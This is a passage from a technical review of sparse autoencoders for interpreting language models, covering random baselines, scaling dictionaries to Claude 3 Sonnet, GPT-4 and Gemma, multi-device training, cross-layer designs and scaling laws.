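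However, these figures don't all come from the same baseline. The averages over three training runs for BatchTopK with 160 active latents were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
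| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder, which scored 0.69 on probing, did much worse on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL but did much worse on probing with five latents. Across the models and layers tested, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

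The RAVEL results from the other two settings are inconclusive. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder autoencoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained one. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for cause and up to 1 for isolation, so its average can be as high as 0.5. Scores near 0.5 may therefore mean that the edits hardly worked for any of the autoencoders, including the trained ones.

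*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* originally concluded in its abstract that current autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version is presented as a critique of evaluation methods, and concludes that current measures are not enough to certify that autoencoders do this. The evidence fits the revised conclusion better.

### What a random baseline can still learn

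The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that none of these baselines removes everything the autoencoder learns. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn to activate on French text or legal terms. That is enough to score well on sparse probing and automated interpretability, which don't use the decoder.

A soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal more. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any column, at a similarity of 0.8 or more, is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a column doesn't have to get that close to be useful. If r is its random starting direction and u is a feature perpendicular to r, the column can move to

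0.8·r + 0.6·u

This satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 73,728 random columns would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. Fully trained autoencoders on SynthSAEBench have average similarities in a range that includes 0.6, so 0.6 is not obviously a failure to learn.

Tighter constraints give a better test. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, a column can have a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to the direction it must stay close to. Under this constraint, explained variance fell to 0.691, the score for probing with one latent fell to 0.637, and the RAVEL score fell to 0.681. The RAVEL score is still close to the trained autoencoder's 0.720, which supports the concern that RAVEL is not very sensitive to the exact directions.

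*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) used the same kind of baseline to compare how much removing a latent changes the subject model's output. The change was 2.1 times as large for a trained dictionary as for an untrained one, but only 1.19 times as large as for a soft-frozen one. Most of the advantage therefore came from training the encoder, although how much depended on how tightly the decoder was frozen.

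### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Researchers can also test the diagnostics on a subject model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the trained token embeddings in some copies. They also tested the models as they were before training.

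Automated interpretability scores were often similar for the trained and random models, especially at the larger sizes, and reconstruction scores were broadly similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different embedding each time. Interpretability scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

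A random network still receives structured input. Suppose its input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is sparse. A random linear layer W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active, but their directions are now the columns of WD. An autoencoder can find a direction for the word "bridge" in such a network, and the description of that direction can be correct, even though the network has learned nothing about bridges. In toy experiments, random layers with a nonlinearity also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

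One difference did show up between trained and random models. For each latent, they measured how its activity was spread over distinct tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's activity on token t in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four has an entropy of 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract latents. In random models it stayed low. But entropy is no measure of quality by itself, since it was also high for the control with random embeddings.

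Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing scores, and Chen later showed that a judge can often pass fuzzing tests by counting the marked tokens. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* says second-hand that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but blamed them partly on the scoring method. The scoring method can't be the whole explanation, because detection scores, which don't use marks, were also similar in the models for which Heap and colleagues report them.

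Random models do not always look like trained ones, either. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models.

### Which measures separate trained from random?

A stricter control randomises the whole autoencoder. As part of the May 2026 audit, Chanin compared a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a random one whose threshold gave it the same L0:

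| Measure | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.002 |

The trained autoencoder scored higher on every measure. Without that comparison, the random autoencoder's 0.744 on sparse probing could look like a weak but meaningful result. Its interpretability score is close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "none". SCR clearly separates the two autoencoders but failed other checks in the same audit. Separating trained from random autoencoders is therefore a minimum requirement for a measure, and doesn't show that the measure ranks good dictionaries correctly.

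Tests on specific tasks can more sharply separate trained dictionaries from one with a frozen decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a causal test that does this using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to predict "Mary" as the next word.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match related items, such as mathematical statements or terms in different languages, and gave rare latents more weight. The researchers required in advance that the trained dictionary beat a random one of the same width and sparsity in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. They ended up making 17 comparisons, of which the trained dictionary won 16 and tied one. The random dictionary also did worse than the original activations in every main comparison, so sparsity and width alone did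 not explain the result.

For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one on photographs that people had labelled with concepts. Scores based on matching latents to those labels were much lower for the untrained autoencoder, and TAPAScore was almost zero. Two other published scores hardly differed, and a third was higher for the untrained autoencoder.

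## What had to change between a one-layer model and the largest models?

The autoencoder's two equations have hardly changed since 2023. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet have the same ReLU encoder and linear decoder as the ones Bricken and colleagues had trained eight months earlier on a one-layer transformer. Almost everything else changed, including where the activations come from, how training enforces sparsity, how many latents survive training and how researchers divide the work between machines. Later projects trained dictionaries for every layer instead of just one, and then dictionaries that each cover several layers at once.

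The main training runs compare as follows. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Subject model | Site | Width | Tokens | L0 | Sparsity method | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion | – | L1 | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | Mainly residual stream | Up to 8 times the dimensions | 5 to 50 million | – | L1 | Many at MLP sites |
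| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, halfway through | 1, 4 and 34 million | – | Under 300 | L1 | 2%, 35% and 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | 16 million | 40 billion | – | TopK | 7% |
| Lieberum and colleagues (Gemma Scope) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Attention, MLP and residual stream | 16k to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion | Several levels | JumpReLU | – |
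| McDougall and colleagues (Gemma Scope 2) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Attention, MLP and residual stream | 16k to 1 million | – | Targets of 10 to 150 | JumpReLU | – |
| He and colleagues (Qwen3-Instruct SAE) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Attention, MLP and residual stream (8B: residual stream only) | 16k and 65k for the 1.7B model | Up to 9 billion | Targets of 80 and 160 | JumpReLU | – |

### Small models first

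Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model because it is easy to check. A latent's effect on the model's output is approximately linear, and a model that small probably has fewer features to find. They ran 40 million passages through it, kept the activations for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion activations. They trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of these without repeating any.

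One of the latents responded to Arabic script. Arabic characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so a program could estimate how likely each piece of text was to be Arabic. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was most strongly active. The latent was not active on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", but another Arabic latent was.

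Bricken and colleagues then removed the latent's contribution, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also looked for an equivalent neuron, but the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Finally, they trained a second transformer from a different random seed and a separate dictionary for it. One latent in that dictionary had activity that correlated at 0.91 with the original latent's.

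At about the same time, Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to models with several layers, with much less training. They trained on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three passes, which took less than an hour on a single GPU. The method worked best on the residual stream. At MLP sites, so many latents died that there were sometimes fewer live latents than neurons. Using separate encoder and decoder weights, as most later designs do, kept more latents alive.

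Their reconstructions also lost a lot of information. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, the exponential of its prediction loss, from 25 to 40. That is a delta LM loss of ln(40/25), or about 0.47. The latents were more interpretable than other sets of directions, but this advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one.

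It was therefore unclear in 2023 whether the method would work on a large model, or whether anyone could afford to try. Bricken and colleagues considered an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide. The dictionary's million latents would each need 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, making 20 billion weights in total. Finding rare features might also require a substantial part of the original model's training text. They thought training the autoencoder could plausibly cost more than training the original model.

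### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues reduced the compute needed by training on the residual stream instead of the MLP's neurons, because the residual stream has fewer dimensions. In the one-layer model, for example, the MLP had 512 neurons and the residual stream had 128 dimensions. They picked the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Anthropic did not publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

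"Scaling Monosemanticity" kept the L1 penalty, but multiplied each latent's activation by the length of its decoder column. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average.

The main weakness of these runs was the number of dead latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2.7 million latents were live in the dictionary of 4 million, and 11.7 million in the dictionary of 34 million, so an eightfold increase in width produced only about 4.3 times as many live latents. This test may slightly overstate the number of dead latents, because a working latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in the sample.

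The latents were more abstract than those in the one-layer model, so they needed different tests. No simple program can recognise every reference to the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade the activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent. They also gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages, and this latent had the highest average activation of any latent on each sentence. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the researchers set the latent to ten times its maximum value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

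Another latent responded to functions that perform addition in computer code. It fired on the name of a function that added two numbers and on the name of a second function that called the first, but not when the second function called one that multiplied. Forcing the latent to five times its maximum activation made the model treat a multiplication as an addition and give 3 as the result of 1 × 2.

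Latents in the residual stream could be copies of neurons in earlier layers, which write to the stream. Templeton and colleagues checked this for a random sample of latents from the dictionary of 1 million. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Random latents were also easier to interpret than random neurons, on average.

### GPT-4

Gao and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with TopK and used the auxiliary loss, AuxK, to revive dead latents. They trained on a later layer than Templeton and colleagues had, expecting it to contain many features without being too specialised for predicting the next token. At the end of training, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead. The remaining 15 million or so outnumbered the live latents in the Claude dictionary, which was twice as wide. The two dictionaries were trained on different models,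 so the comparison is more useful for assessing wasted capacity than for judging which dictionary is better.

Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their largest GPT-4 autoencoder until it stopped improving. All their training passages were 64 tokens long, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They found latents for complex ideas, such as algebraic rings, and latents that responded to one concept in several languages. But when they looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, many did not fit a single meaning.

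### Splitting a dictionary across devices

A dictionary with millions of latents does not fit on one chip. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, an autoencoder with 16 million latents has about 137 billion weights. Storing the weights, their gradients and Adam's running averages at four bytes per value takes about 2 TiB of memory. Gao and colleagues split their largest autoencoder 512 ways, which in this example would leave 4 GiB per device.

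The usual split gives each device its own share of the latents, with their encoder rows and decoder columns. This is called tensor sharding. A training step then works as follows:

1. Every device receives the same activations and scores its own latents.
2. The devices compare their highest scores to find the k largest overall.
3. Each device adds up the columns of its own active latents, multiplied by their strengths.
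4. The devices add their partial sums together, which gives the reconstruction.
5. Each device uses the reconstruction error to update its own weights.

TopK needs the second step because it keeps only the k highest-scoring latents, so each latent's score must be compared with all the others. To limit communication between devices, Gao and colleagues let each device send at most about twice its even share of the k latents as candidates. A JumpReLU autoencoder can skip this step because each latent has its own threshold.

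The alternative, data sharding, gives every device a full copy of the autoencoder and a different part of the batch. The devices must combine their gradients for every weight at each step. With 131,072 latents and 4,096 dimensions, those gradients take up 4 GiB. Under tensor sharding, the devices combine their reconstructions instead, which take up only 64 MiB for a batch of 4,096 tokens.

Lieberum and colleagues still preferred data sharding for their narrowest dictionaries, with about 16,000 latents. At that width, moving activations onto the chips took longer than computing the updates, and splitting the batch reduced the amount of data each chip had to receive. They used tensor sharding for wider dictionaries. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch on eight of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

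Skipping inactive latents saves computation only with special GPU routines called sparse kernels, because standard matrix multiplication processes a zero like any other number. Gao and colleagues found that, at the largest scales, a simple implementation could be ten times slower than their optimised one.

Gao and colleagues suggested combining autoencoders with the mixture-of-experts design, in which each input passes through only part of a network. This would also reduce the computation needed for scoring, because the autoencoder would not have to score every latent for every token.

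### Many autoencoders on one stream

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on one layer. Gemma Scope contains more than 400, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels separately. Gemma Scope's autoencoders have hundreds of billions of parameters in total, and the project used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

At this scale, reading activations from disk became as much of a problem as computing with them. A single training job already needed fast disks, and ten jobs, each with a different sparsity level, would read ten times as much data if each read the activations separately.

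Lieberum and colleagues put servers between the disks and the training jobs. For each site and layer, several servers each read one section of the stored data and kept a buffer of batches in memory. All the jobs for that site drew from the same buffers, so the servers read each batch from disk once instead of once per job. Jobs ran at different speeds and some crashed, so each job kept a list of the batches it had used, and a server could go through the data again to supply any that a slow job had missed.

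This meant that different autoencoders did not always train on the same activations in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues considered that a minor drawback given the time saved, though it makes comparisons between their autoencoders slightly less controlled.

### Every layer of an open model

Few people outside Anthropic and OpenAI could build on the runs for Claude and GPT-4, because the subject models' weights are private. The open releases use smaller subject models and narrower dictionaries but cover far more of each model.

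Even so, the widest dictionaries are available at only a few layers. Gemma Scope has dictionaries with a million latents at three layers each of the 2B and 9B models. For the 27B model, it has autoencoders at only three layers, with 131,072 latents each. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the 27B model with dictionaries of 16,000 or 256,000 latents, but its widest dictionaries cover only the residual stream at four depths.

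Google DeepMind (2025) argues for covering larger models because some behaviour appears only at scale. Its example is C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that helped researchers discover a potential cancer treatment pathway. Gemma Scope 2 does not cover that model, so the example is a reason to study large models but not yet a result of doing so. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team also says it has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

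He et al. describe two further open suites that cover every layer, Llama Scope for Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-Scope for the Qwen3 family. Their own suite, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, needed only 14 GPUs. It covers all layers of the 1.7B and 4B models but only the residual stream at layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model.

Qwen3-Instruct SAE studies chat models but trains its autoencoders on text from educational web pages, whereas Gemma Scope 2 used conversations for its chat versions.

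### Why work moved to several layers at once

Training a separate dictionary for every layer captures many features more than once. The residual stream is a running total, so a direction that layer 5 writes may still be there at layer 20, and each autoencoder in between has to learn it again. Cunningham and colleagues had already noticed latents in different layers that seemed to represent the same thing and often pointed in similar directions. Anyone tracing a computation through 20 layers might find 20 latents for one feature that persists across them.

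The opposite problem, called cross-layer superposition, is that several layers may build one feature together. Each layer contributes a part, and an autoencoder trained on one layer's output captures only that part.

Anthropic researchers introduced two designs for these problems in 2024. The first, the crosscoder, is an autoencoder that uses the same latents to reconstruct several sets of activations, which can come from different models or from different layers of one model. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders for four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, which are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22 in Gemma 3 1B.

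In these crosscoders, each latent reads from a single layer but has a separate decoder column for that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer k is

x̂ₖ = bₖ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢₖ

where the sum includes every latent i that reads from layer k or an earlier layer, and dᵢₖ is that latent's column for layer k. A latent that reads from layer 13 can help to reconstruct layers 13, 17 and 22, but not layer 7. McDougall and colleagues call this restriction weak causality. It prevents the crosscoder from explaining an early activation with information that the subject model has not yet computed.

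The second design, the cross-layer transcoder, applies the same idea to what the MLPs compute. Its latents read the MLP inputs, and their columns predict the MLP outputs:

ŷₖ = bₖ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢₖ

Here ŷₖ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer k, and the sum again includes the latents that read from layer k or earlier. One can also add a skip connection at each layer, as in a skip transcoder. If ten MLPs each strengthen the same feature a little, one latent with ten columns can replace ten separate latents.

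Attribution graphs show which of these latents influenced one another and the model's prediction on a given prompt. McDougall and colleagues found that graphs from cross-layer transcoders were generally sparser than those from single-layer transcoders. On an example prompt for Gemma 3 1B, fewer latents accounted for the same share of the total influence in the cross-layer graph. Skip connections made both kinds of graph more compact.

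A smaller graph is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. A latent that reads from layer 3 and writes directly to layer 20 leaves out whatever the layers in between do. This describes the model well if the feature only persists through those layers, but it is misleading if they recompute the feature.

### What several layers cost

If each layer has the same number of latents, the number of encoder blocks grows in step with the number of layers. The number of decoder blocks grows much faster, because every layer's latents need columns for their own layer and all later ones. With n layers, that makes

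n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2

blocks. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a transcoder across all of them needs 351 decoder blocks, where separate transcoders would need 26. A model with 52 layers would need 1,378. Doubling the depth therefore almost quadruples the decoder's size, and without sparse kernels it almost quadruples the decoder's computation as well.

McDougall and colleagues dealt with computation and memory separately. They adapted Gao's sparse kernels so that the decoder uses only the columns of each token's active latents. If a token activates 150 latents across a model with n layers, each latent writes to at most n layers, so the decoder adds at most 150n columns. Computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

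Even with sparse kernels, the decoder's size grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues split the decoder over many devices and used as little data sharding as possible, since combining gradients for so many weights would be slow. Computing demands still limited their release, in which the crosscoders cover four layers and only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, have cross-layer transcoders.

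### Starting from single-layer dictionaries

To save more time, McDougall and colleagues built the multi-layer models from single-layer autoencoders they had already trained, since these train faster and are easier to run in parallel. They had used the Matryoshka method to train these autoencoders, so the first few thousand latents of each could serve as a smaller dictionary.

Simply joining such parts from different layers gave a crosscoder with many near-duplicates. The procedure they settled on avoids most of these:

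1. Start with the earliest layer and choose latents from the beginning of its dictionary.
2. For each chosen latent, find its closest match in every later layer's dictionary, by taking the dot product of the chosen latent's decoder column with the later latents' encoder rows.
3. Cross those matches off the list.
4. Move to the next layer and choose from the latents that remain.

The dot product in the second step measures how strongly the later latent would respond to what the earlier one writes. If layer 7 has a latent for French text, for instance, the procedure replaces the French latent at layer 13 with something new.

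The combined model starts with too many active latents because each layer brings its own. Training therefore begins with a high L0 target, equal to the sum for all the chosen latents, and lowers it to the final value over 50,000 steps. This was meant to keep training stable, and according to the experiments on artificial data, lowering the target is also safer than raising it.

McDougall and colleagues followed one crosscoder through training and found that its decoder columns moved away from their starting directions, which came from single-layer latents, but remained fairly similar to them. They take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a multi-layer model needs to learn. It could also mean that training settles on a solution close to wherever it starts. Training a crosscoder from random weights on the same activations would help to distinguish these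 explanations. If it arrived at similar columns, that would support McDougall and colleagues' interpretation.

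## Can the effect of more latents, data and compute be predicted?

The largest dictionaries cost so much to train that researchers want to estimate the result in advance. They do this with scaling laws, which are formulas that they fit to small runs and extend to larger ones. Most have the form

error = a · x^(−b) + c

where x is the amount of some resource, such as compute or latents. Each doubling of x multiplies the first term by 2^(−b), so with b = 0.2 it removes about 13% of that term. The constant c is error that more of the resource does not remove.

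Gao and colleagues asked how low the error of their TopK autoencoders can go for a given compute budget, even if training has not finished. They also asked what error an autoencoder of a given width and sparsity reaches once further training stops helping. The formula that Koriagin and colleagues fitted for repeated activations deals with a different resource, the supply of distinct data.

### The best error for a compute budget

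For GPT-4 activations, the fitted law was

error = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

Here the error is the fraction of variance unexplained, and C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At a millionth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives an error of 0.269. Ten times as much compute lowers it to 0.237. Halving the part of the error that compute can remove would take about 3,800 times as much compute. The smallest autoencoders did not fit the trend.

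Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" to train autoencoders for the lowest error a given compute budget allows. The best width grows with the budget, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower error simply because it has more latents to choose from. Identifying the 32 active latents takes about 330 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 and about 650 bits in one of 16 million. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a longer description of each activation, even though the number of active latents stays the same.

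### The error at convergence

Training to convergence allows a comparison at a fixed width m and a fixed number of active latents k. The joint law for GPT-4, with its published constants rearranged, is

error = 0.61 · k^0.26 · m^(−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k)) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085)

The first term is the error that more latents can remove. Its exponent contains both k and m, so the benefit of increasing one depends on the other. Widening the dictionary helps more when more latents are active. The second term is the error floor, which depends only on k.

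Take a dictionary of 131,072 latents and double its width:

| Active latents | Width exponent | Removable error | Floor | Total error | Total after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 | 0.395 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 | 0.313 |

With 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary's width removes 10.7% of the removable error, and explained variance rises from 58.1% to 60.5%. With 128 active latents, doubling the width removes 14.2% of the removable error. Halving that error would take a dictionary about 71 times as wide with 32 active latents and about 23 times as wide with 128.

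Doubling the number of active latents also has a larger effect in a larger dictionary. It cuts the removable error by about 10% in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and by 15% in one of 131,072.

The law applies only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that the trends changed at 512 active latents, where the total number of latents mattered much less. Many latents at that setting were dense, and the autoencoder seemed to have begun learning the directions of greatest variance instead of a sparse code.

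The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, because a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct anything. They attribute it to activations mixing components with different amounts of structure, with the error on less structured components falling more slowly as width increases. When they trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions, the width exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the width therefore removes less than 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on the real activations. Error that falls as slowly as it does on noise looks constant over any range of widths that researchers can train.

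The compute law has a fitted floor of 0.09, but the joint law's floor is still 0.16 with 512 active latents, so neither floor is a firm limit. Both laws describe the measured range better than they describe an infinitely wide dictionary.

Wider dictionaries also need more data to converge. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as m^0.6 for GPT-2 small and m^0.65 for GPT-4, where m is the number of latents, so doubling the width for GPT-4 takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues point out that data can't grow more slowly than width indefinitely, because the average latent would be active on fewer and fewer training tokens, and eventually on almost none.

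### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32 active latents on subject models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture. The larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. Their width exponents were also smaller, meaning that error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened, so the gap in required width grows as the target error falls. For example, if the exponent were 0.20 for a small model and 0.16 for a large one, halving the removable error would take a dictionary 32 times as wide for the small model and 76 times as wide for the large one.

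They show this as a set of curves and give no formula for the required width. They also hold k fixed, although a larger model may have more features present on each token, so some of the extra difficulty could come from using too few active latents.

### Choosing width and training time for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers used scaling laws to choose the number of latents and training steps for a fixed compute budget. If the activations' dimension and the other settings stay the same, training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps, so the same budget can train more latents for fewer steps or fewer latents for more steps.

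To compare the options, they needed a single score. They used the training loss, which was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. Anthropic's April 2024 update describes the method on a four-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet:

1. Train autoencoders with many combinations of width and number of steps, keeping the other settings fixed.
2. For each compute budget, find the combination with the lowest loss.
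3. Fit power laws to the best loss, width and number of steps.
4. Try several learning rates at the best combinations. The best rate fell as the budget grew, and the researchers extended that trend to the larger runs.

The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. If the number of latents grew as compute to the power 0.55, the best use of ten times the compute would be about 3.5 times as many latents and 2.8 times as many steps. Templeton and colleagues used this analysis to set the number of steps for the dictionary of 34 million latents, but warn that the best balance between latents and steps may change with more compute.

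*Scaling Monosemanticity* used the loss to score dictionaries because those with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. The researchers had little confidence that it was the best score, and most of the latents in the widest dictionary still died.

Two training plans with nearly the same loss can also produce different codes. Anthropic reports cases in which halving the width and training for twice as long, which takes the same compute, changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active latents by 30%.

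### How common must a concept be to get its own latent?

The loss does not show which concepts a wider dictionary adds. Templeton and colleagues studied this by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

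Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the dictionary of 34 million latents included one for only about 60% of the boroughs. Chemical elements whose names appeared often in text similar to the training data almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

The researchers then counted 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

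1 / (number of live latents)

The widest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided once the number of live latents was divided out.

Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection with Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with N live latents represents the N most common concepts, the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

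By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents. With activations of 4,096 dimensions, the dictionary would have about 8 trillion weights. It would also need far more data, since the 40 billion tokens used for the GPT-4 autoencoder would contain only about 40 examples of the concept. If each feature must appear a fixed number of times in training, the data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Slower growth, as m^0.65, was enough for reconstruction error to converge because rare features barely affect the average error.

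Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, security vulnerabilities and other broad subjects that people often write about. This matters for safety because a particular method of sabotage might come up too rarely for a general-purpose dictionary to have a latent for it. Failing to find one is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Training the autoencoder on text that mentions the concept more often might help, but we can't tell how much from this experiment. The autoencoders' training text closely resembled Claude's own, so the threshold could depend on how often a concept appears in either.

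In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah estimates how many features the Claude dictionary might be missing. The dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, there may be at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contains. Olah compares these rare features to dark matter and thinks it may be impossible to find the rarest without much more efficient methods.

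The estimate assumes that each place has its own feature, which may not be true. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A dictionary can therefore contain information about a concept without having a latent for it, and anyone searching for a single latent would miss that information.

### Features that keep absorbing latents

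The frequency rule makes sense if each feature needs one latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask what happens when some features need many. They treat training as a problem of dividing m latents among features. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = m

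where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature when it is present. This assumes that the features occupy perpendicular directions and that no latent serves two features, neither of which is quite true of real dictionaries.

If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough to represent each feature, and the best use of m latents is to represent the m most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the total frequency of the features left out is proportional to m^(−α). The loss that more latents could still remove therefore follows a power law in m, and each added latent represents a new feature.

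Other features, called feature manifolds, vary continuously. A feature could take any position on a circle like the one for the days of the week, for example. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1. But a point halfway between two of them requires both at a strength of 0.71, which adds 1.41 to the L1 norm. A fifth latent in that direction would add only 1.

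Adding latents keeps lowering the L1 norm needed to represent points on the circle. With evenly spaced latents, its highest value is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on a circle, the latents spread out in this way, each covering a small arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of them. The extra latents lower the L1 norm but don't obviously make the description more informative, and they are no longer available for rarer features.

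To see when this ruins the returns to width, suppose the loss on every feature falls as nᵢ^(−β). In the best division, one more latent must reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. That gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β))

The outcome depends on whether α or β is larger:

| | β greater than α | β less than α |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls as | m^(−α) | m^(−β) |
| Features found grow as | m | m^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

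When β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. When β is smaller than α, the number grows more slowly than width because most of the new latents go to common manifolds. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as wide yields only about five times as many features.

Even one manifold can have this effect. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with β much smaller than α, and every other feature was either on or off. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

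The loss follows a power law in both cases, and its exponent is the smaller of α and β. A smooth scaling curve therefore can't show whether the new latents represent new features or split old ones.

### Do real models have this problem?

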